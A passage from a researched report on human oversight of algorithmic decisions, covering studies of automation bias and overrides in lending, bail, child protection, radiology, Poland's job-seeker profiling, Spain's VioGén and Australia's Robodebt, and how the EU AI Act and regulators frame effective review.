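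Hotline staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score understated the risk and about 30% of the others. Of these investigated cases, social workers accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had picked out families who needed help.

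This is good evidence that people can correct a system, but staff still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. The staff also had advantages that a loan officer may lack. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived.

The trial by Grimon and Mills is more recent and has a stronger design. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult the software's score. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower for those whose teams had access to the score. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and did not simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort reconstructing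 a family's history and left them more attention for things it did not cover, such as recent changes at home.

The trial tested the effect of giving people a score, not the effect of adding people to an automated process. Legal and practical constraints ruled out leaving any families to the software alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the software would have done by itself, but this estimate depends on their statistical modelling.

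*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that people use relevant information that an algorithm lacks. Advisers at Georgia State University received software alerts about students at risk of failing, and also met the students. The researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were still related to students' later results after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. If they were, the advisers may have been acting on relevant information missing from that data. About two in three interventions passed this test, and the advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. Passing does not prove expertise, because data of this kind cannot fully separate advisers' skill in choosing the right students from other explanations.

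### What loan officers add

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the loan case. Human evaluators and an algorithm assessed real loan applications together, and their joint decisions were better than those of either alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The corrections mostly prevented good applicants from being rejected, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

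The evaluators in this experiment disagreed with the algorithm most usefully when its stated reasons seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. They did not always need private facts about the applicant to do this. For example, an officer who sees that a system has counted five years in the same job as a sign of instability has good reason to doubt the score, even without speaking to the applicant.

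*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI system recommended whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. A loan officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The researchers calculated the profit on each loan and estimated what it would have been under the AI's recommendation. On average, the officers increased profit by about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. They added more profit when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the family would support the borrower or why the business had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same home town as the borrower, which may have made them too lenient, and when they were likely to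 be tired.

The comparison is limited because the profit under the AI's recommendation is hypothetical and the sample excludes applicants whom the company refused. Too few borrowers failed to repay the principal to show whether the officers were better at predicting that. Still, the result is consistent with an earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta with 428 lenders, some of whom could adjust a machine-generated credit score. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk further, especially with private clients without social media accounts, on which the machine presumably had less data.

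A human reviewer's knowledge of the context can also count against an applicant, so asking for a review may not help them. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for checks by its staff. *Second Opinions*, a paper accepted by the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that these borrowers paid higher interest rates than others with identical observable credit profiles. The staff's adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted.

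However, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found in a randomised experiment on car loans that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The experiment compared the algorithm with people doing the whole job, so it does not contradict the case for a reviewer who corrects occasional errors. But it suggests that the reviewer should start from the algorithm's estimate, as the officer did with the 18%, and not from their own impression of the applicant.

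### Why most overrides by judges failed

Bail judges in a large American city had an algorithm's recommendation and information that the algorithm lacked. They had to release most defendants while minimising the number who would miss court or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, in both accuracy and fairness.

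The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a simple count of misconduct would make strict judges look better just for releasing fewer people. They also estimated how detained defendants would have behaved, which was possible because cases reached judges almost at random. In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues calculate that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

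Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants. Their results seem to differ because they used the additional information differently. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Access to more information was not enough, because most judges could not tell which parts of it mattered.

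### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

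The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the pattern with the same AI accuracy in two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
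| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. The participants judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

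Stronger models have therefore not removed the problem. They may make it more common, since a more capable AI outperforms its reviewer on more tasks. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it does not directly cover most credit scoring. Its figure for the better of the two comes from only 171 of 1,955 measurements. Neither average describes a reviewer who has learned something important that the AI could not know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that situation. In its experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

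This gives the bank a reason to have the officer ask the applicant why the payments went missing, instead of only rereading the system's inputs.

### The argument from individual justice

All this evidence is about reviewers' results. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, instead defends human judgment by appealing to individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases. People who want humans to temper algorithmic decisions often assume this idea, and Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

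The argument is strongest against the idea that better data would solve the problem. A system that learns from past cases can only treat a new case as resembling some of them. If the bank added hospital stays to the inputs, the system would compare the applicant with a smaller and more similar group, but the estimate would still describe a group. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes a related point about courts, arguing that the law has traditionally drawn its credibility from carefully evaluating the individual, whereas predictive algorithms rely on patterns in populations.

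One difficulty for Binns's argument is that the officer who multiplied the odds by 0.4 was also generalising, because that figure came from a belief about other applicants who had been in hospital. To judge the applicant purely on the merits, an officer would have to ask something else, such as whether it is fair to hold an illness against the applicant at all.

A person's knowledge of the context matters most where the decision is partly about what someone deserves. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges in Virginia who received risk scores for sentencing were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may reasonably think a young offender less to blame, though the leniency looks like a mistake if the aim is only to predict reoffending. It also had a drawback, since the scores did not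 bring the gains in public safety that their designers had expected. The argument for this kind of judgement is weaker in lending, which is more purely a matter of prediction, and where a loan that applicants cannot repay does not help them.

Discretion can also be unfair to other applicants. If one officer puts the hospital ratio at 0.4 and a colleague puts it at 0.8, the first will approve the loan and the second will refuse it. Two people with identical histories would then get different decisions depending on which officer reviewed their file. A system that ignores hospital stays would at least treat them alike.

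Levitina (2024) warns in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that reviewers can bring prejudice as well as inconsistency. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly from preference and partly from beliefs about who repays. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Kentucky bail study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, links departures from recommendations to longer sentences for Black people.

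However, human discretion does not always widen disparities. In the child-protection trial, Black children with low scores were much less likely to face an investigation when teams could see the score. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Seeing the score seems to have reduced the workers' bias. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the workers protected Hispanic and low-income children from extra investigations that the software alone would have caused.

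A bank can reduce the inconsistency by turning what its officers learn into a rule. If hospital stays regularly explain missed payments by people who go on to repay, the bank can ask every applicant about such stays and make the same adjustment each time. It would then have to meet the stricter conditions for automated decisions that use health data. The rule would also cover only the circumstances that someone at the bank has thought of, so a person would still need to consider unusual explanations.

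## How often do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's errors but miss many, and the rate varies too much between tasks for a single figure to be useful. In one recent experiment, radiologists followed deliberately altered AI advice about a third of the time. In another, the typical reader missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed. Reviewers also overturn correct outputs, and where errors are rare, they can introduce more errors than they correct.

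### An experiment in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system and published the full results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). A shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the method.

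The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict both results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

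Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The reviewers followed the fair and generic models equally often, but rarely followed either. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

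The models nevertheless changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. They showed no such preference when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the generic model, which itself favoured men. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The results seem to fall between the two. The professionals ignored most of the advice, but it still moved them somewhat toward the model's recommendations, whether or not those were fair.

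An important limit of the experiment as a test of review is that the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more, so they lacked the kind of useful knowledge a loan officer gains by speaking to the applicant. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they needed clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

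### Why reviewers follow wrong outputs

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on a wrong output. The loan officer does this if they refuse the applicant because of the 18%, even though a bank statement in the file shows that one of the "missed" payments arrived on time. A reviewer may also overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. For example, an applicant might type an extra zero in their income, and an officer who sees no warning might approve the loan without reading the payslips.

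One reason reviewers miss errors is that they trust the system's expertise. The EDPS points out that people hesitate to challenge a system that performs difficult calculations or uses specialised data. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites research from 1992 in which people tended to side with the automation when they trusted it more than their own judgement. For example, a loan officer who can't work out a default risk by hand has little basis for challenging the system's estimate of 18%.

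Language models may add to this trust because they give advice in fluent prose, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues. The idea is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested it directly.

Checking also takes time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Time pressure by itself has a less consistent effect, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. This may be because a proper check takes longer for some tasks than for others.

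Fear of blame also encourages reviewers to follow the system. An officer who approves a loan against the system's advice will have to explain the decision if the borrower defaults, but one who follows the advice and refuses a good applicant will probably never hear about it.

Finally, vigilance falls when errors are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias as a problem of how people allocate attention. If 1 in 200 outputs contains an error that an officer could find, an officer who checks 40 files a day will come across about one such error a week. On most days, careful and careless checking produce the same result, and attention drifts to other work. The EDPS gives an extreme example from 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television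 show.

### Rejecting good outputs

Making people more sceptical of wrong advice does not necessarily make them better at accepting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9% of the time. But the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

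The experiment defined algorithm aversion broadly, as any failure to follow correct advice. This includes people who distrusted the advice and people who had reached a different answer and stuck to it. The result is the same for the person affected by the decision. It can be serious, as with the bail judges described earlier, most of whom made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm.

### Experiments with doctors

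Medicine has the clearest measurements, because researchers can plant errors in cases where they know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

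| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misjudged most of the wrongly labelled cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because the system was simulated.

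In a British experiment published in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases. In these cases, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they used the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop, because *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract from the same team (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), describes ten readers from the NHS screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience.

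The readers coped better with false alarms. In the 14 cases where the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool shows a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. So a missing mark may be more dangerous than a wrong one, which at least gives the reader something to examine. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only ten readers and the tool was wrong in almost half the cases.

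AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* appears to describe the same study, in which six radiologists read 200 examinations and the investigators shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Such small shifts are hard to notice, and most real errors are not obvious either.

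Training people to use AI only partly protects them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%.

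That average understates the harm done by the errors because it includes the three unaltered cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so it matters less that GPT-4o is now an old model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make doctors better at noticing the ones that remain.

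Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a language model with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the model's assessments. The comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

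Outside medicine, University of Washington researchers asked people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. Some of the advice was neutral and some had a moderate or severe racial bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. People tended to adopt the bias of the advice they saw, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed their models only slightly more often than chance. This difference is a good reason not to apply one experiment's rate to a bank that has never measured its own.

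### Poland: staff who disliked the system but followed it

The Polish job-seeker profiling described earlier shows how reviewers can accept outputs they don't believe in. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data, some from an interview in which staff had to fit each answer into a fixed list, such as 22 options for the person's main obstacle to finding work. Staff could override the resulting category, but early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They were overworked and feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override.

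They thought much less of the system than this suggests. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third category, where people received little help in practice.

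In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which staff work. In her study of the Polish system, she finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all influence oversight. If she is right, teaching Polish advisers about automation bias would have achieved little while their managers discouraged overrides.

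The profiling continued despite staff overrides, and the Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. The court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Spain: VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports abuse by a partner will suffer further violence. An officer interviews her and answers a list of questions, and the resulting score determines how much protection she gets. Officers can change the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

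AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes that figure to a 2014 study, so it may be older than it looks. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a Spanish foundation, gives the same percentage and concludes that officers are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. According to elDiario.es, the interior ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million risk assessments.

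The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after police accepted a low rating. Her neighbours and the staff at her children's school said that police had never interviewed them, though the school had seen signs of trouble. The low score gave the officers no reason to look for information that might have made them doubt it.

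Despite the 55 cases, the scores seem to help identify women at greater risk. About 83% of active cases in 2024 had one of the lower ratings, but these ratings accounted for 56% of the killings examined. On those figures, women with higher ratings were almost four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. The comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years. The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner, and it credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% to about 15% of cases.

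Spain has since replaced the system. VioGén 2 began operating in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). CCOO, a trade union, notes that the protocol abolished the lowest risk level, so every woman now has at least a "low" rating. In March 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for a review of the new protocols and said that the system had rated three of the last four women killed in the region as low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). The 95% figure predates these changes, and officers may now behave differently.

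### Australia: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often issued a debt notice when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many employees processed them without properly reviewing them, because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy.

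The EDPS considers that these employees had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. Robodebt differs from the radiologists' experiments, where readers wanted to find the cancers and failed, because the employer had given its reviewers a reason not to look for errors.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Reviewers who agree with a system 95% of the time could be catching all of its errors or almost none. Suppose two police forces each receive 1,000 risk scores, of which 50 are wrong. Officers in the first force correct exactly those 50, while officers in the second change 50 scores at random, which corrects two or three errors and makes about 47 correct scores wrong. Both forces agree with the system 95% of the time, but the first ends up with no errors and the second with about 95.

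The override rate also doesn't count the influence reviewers have before the score appears. A Spanish officer using VioGén who believes a woman is in danger could choose the more serious answer when unsure how to answer a question, which would raise the score without an override. To judge its reviewers, an organisation needs to know how cases turned out, both when the reviewers agreed with the system and when they disagreed. The Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness.

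### A thousand refusals

Suppose the bank's system refuses 1,000 loan applications and 80 of the refusals are wrong, meaning the bank would have approved those loans if it had known all the facts. Loan officers review every refusal. They reverse half of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong refusals (80) | Correct refusals (920) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reverses the refusal | 40 | 46 |
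| Officer confirms the refusal | 40 | 874 |

The number of errors rose from 80 before the review to 86 after it. The 86 errors were 40 wrong refusals that the officers confirmed and 46 loans that they should not have approved. The officers were ten times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one, but there were 11.5 times as many correct refusals as wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if the first ratio is higher than the second.

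The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for the officers to correct more errors than they introduce. If only 20 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the officers would have to be more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one.

Wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one are seldom equally bad, but a simple error count gives them equal weight. Suppose the wrongly refused applicants have an 8% risk of default, like the applicant after the officer learned of the hospital stay, and the wrongly approved applicants have an 18% risk. Under the costs assumed earlier, the 40 corrections earn the bank about as much as 13 repaid loans, while the 46 mistaken approvals lose about as much as 23 repaid loans earn. The review therefore costs the bank the profit from about ten repaid loans, plus the officers' pay.

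The 46 applicants might see it differently. About 38 of them will repay a loan that the bank's policy would have denied them. The other eight will default and may be worse off than if the officer had said no.

In domestic violence cases, the two kinds of error differ much more in the harm they cause. If officers raised 40 risk scores that were too low and 46 that were already correct, there would be more errors overall. The review would still do more good than harm if missing a woman in danger was more than 1.15 times as bad as protecting one who did not need it (46 divided by 40). Almost anyone would accept that, although unnecessary patrols take officers away from other women, and some Spanish officers are responsible for more than 100 victims.

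### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. It finds that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence on automation bias and harmful overrides contradicts. It also finds that, by appearing to solve the problem, the policies lend legitimacy to systems that governments should perhaps not be using at all.

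The second flaw is that human oversight can end the discussion about whether an algorithm is good enough, even when nobody acts in bad faith. A minister who hears that an algorithm makes mistakes can truthfully answer that a trained official always has the final say. Poland's government described its profiling as advisory but also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions, so staff were not really supposed to use their final say.

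Green also argues that such policies shift blame from the people who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it. The EDPS cites a similar idea from the researcher Madeleine Elish, the "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher whom The New York Times interviewed about VioGén, made the same complaint that the system gets the credit when it succeeds, while people are blamed for not monitoring it properly when it fails.

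The staff are not always blamed, however. In 2016 a Spanish judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" VioGén score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 a court held the state responsible for failing to assess the risk adequately and to protect her. The case better supports Green's other concern, since the judge was supposed to be a check on the system but used its score as a reason to refuse the order.

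One reply to Green is that poor review should be improved rather than abandoned. How well reviewers catch errors varies with the conditions. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had heard the original call and could look up the records, noticed many faulty scores. HIIG, a German research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. All this is compatible with Green's argument that a government agency should have evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. None of the three deployments above seems to have met that standard.

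Others defend human review for reasons besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a loan may reasonably want a person to have considered their situation and to explain the decision if asked. This matters to the 920 applicants whom the bank was right to refuse as well as to the other 80. Review also gives the organisation a record of who made the decision and someone who can explain it, which supports the accountability that Lazcoz and de Hert expect of controllers.

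These are good reasons to keep a reviewer only if the reviewer really considers each case. A Robodebt employee working through a quota of notices gave the recipients neither accuracy nor respect. A bank whose officers treat every applicant with care would still need another way to find the 40 wrong refusals they confirm.

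## How should human review be organised, including for AI agents?

An organisation should give its reviewers the power to change a result, enough information and time to judge it, and no incentive to approve cases without proper scrutiny. It should then test them with cases whose right answer it knows, because the number of overrides is weak evidence of how well they review. An AI agent may take dozens of steps for each person, so reviewers should approve the few that are hard to undo, and the organisation should record the rest in a reliable log.

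### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer can do this only if four conditions hold:

- Means to intervene, which they call causal power. The reviewer can change the output or its effects.
- Access to information, or epistemic access. The reviewer knows enough to notice a risk and to see which action would reduce it.
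- Freedom to act, or self-control. The reviewer can choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted or hopelessly bored person may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions. The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight.

Review is ineffective if any one of them is missing. If the loan officer's screen has an "approve" button but a manager routinely reverses every approval above the bank's 12% limit, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Another officer might have real authority and a complete file but little motivation to look for mistakes, because the bank pays a bonus for each file closed.

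The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a particular use. They also argue that power, information and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a bank that denies its officers any one of these cannot fairly blame them for what they miss. People seem to feel this themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

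### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). A provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

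Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of the Act with their four conditions. The table broadly follows their comparison and adds the loan case.

| Condition | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26(2)) | In the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Let the reviewer disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Authority | The officer can approve the loan without a manager's signature |
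| Access to information | Let the reviewer understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs and spot malfunctions | Competence and training | The officer knows what the 18% measures |
| Freedom to act | Let the reviewer decide not to use the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Support, on a broad reading | The caseload leaves time to think |
| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent | Little direct equivalent | No bonus for speed |

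The empty row matters because, according to the EDPS, the Robodebt staff described earlier failed on intentions. Their employer rewarded volume. Even if a provider met every requirement in Article 14, a deployer could still undermine oversight by setting a performance target. Sterz and colleagues found another gap in the list of abilities in Article 14(4), which mentions a system's outputs but not its inputs. An officer who can interpret the 18% correctly also needs to see that it is based on two missed payments.

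The Act leaves much of the organising to the bank. Reviewers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to arrange their own resources. But if a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, and can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance.

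*Article 14*, an annotated edition of the text, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply to the group of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. Until then, the bank's reasons to organise review properly come mainly from data protection law.

### One reviewer's day

Two regulators have published practical lists of what good review involves. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, helps EU institutions assess themselves, though the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance test. The ICO's *Human review* is part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems. Most of the measures in these lists would suit a bank, although neither list was written for loan officers.

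If the bank wants to describe its refusals as human decisions, an officer must review every one before the letter goes out. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that pick out obviously fair results so that reviewers can concentrate on the others, and systems that propose a set of possible answers and refer the case to a person only when the set contains more than one. The bank could use such a tool to decide which files need the longest review, but not to skip any.

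The number of files an officer can review in a day depends on how long a proper review takes. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. If trial reviews take 12 minutes on average, including some phone calls to applicants, and the officer has six hours a day for them, the quota is 30 files a day. A bank with 1,000 refusals a week would need about seven officers. If it employs three, it has to hire more, or admit that some refusals are automated and find a legal ground for them.

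The officer opens the file of the applicant with the two missed payments. The 18% score is hidden at first. The officer sees five years in the same job and two missed payments close together, and writes, "Otherwise steady. Ask what happened." The applicant explains the hospital stay on the phone. The officer reveals the score and the system's reasons only after the call, and then makes a decision.

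The EDPS also wants the screen to mask sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need. This is hard here because the most useful fact in the file is medical. The bank could keep a hospital letter hidden until the officer records why it is relevant.

Both regulators want organisations to log overrides, and the ICO also wants the reviewer's reasons recorded. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave a wrong output alone if changing it means filing a report. The bank can remove that incentive by asking reviewers for a sentence of explanation whether they confirm or override the output. "Confirmed: applicant says payments missed because of gambling debts" takes about as long to write as "Approved: both payments fell during a hospital stay", and an auditor can check either one.

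Some files are too difficult for one person. The officer may think the illness will reduce the applicant's earnings, and a colleague may disagree. The EDPS wants a written procedure for such disputes, and for those between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence, with a tie-breaker and, if necessary, a route to senior management.

Suppose a bank officer notices four applicants in a row whose missed payments fall on the same date at the same lender. This looks like a data fault, and correcting only those four files would leave other affected files wrong. For this situation, the EDPS recommends "stop-the-line" authority, a manufacturing term for a worker's right to halt production. The officer can pause the whole system on suspicion, without reprisal if the suspicion proves wrong. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it can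 be used while developers fix the fault. The fallback also needs staff. If officers can process 60 applications a day by hand and 200 arrive, the bank should already have decided which ones will wait.

An officer who spends every day confirming refusals will probably stop caring eventually. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on job satisfaction, and argues that stimulating tasks and autonomy help reviewers stay attentive. A reviewer who also uses the system to meet a business goal has conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. A loan officer with a sales target may be tempted to approve people who cannot repay, the opposite of the temptation facing the officer with a bonus for speed.

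### How good is the evidence for these measures?

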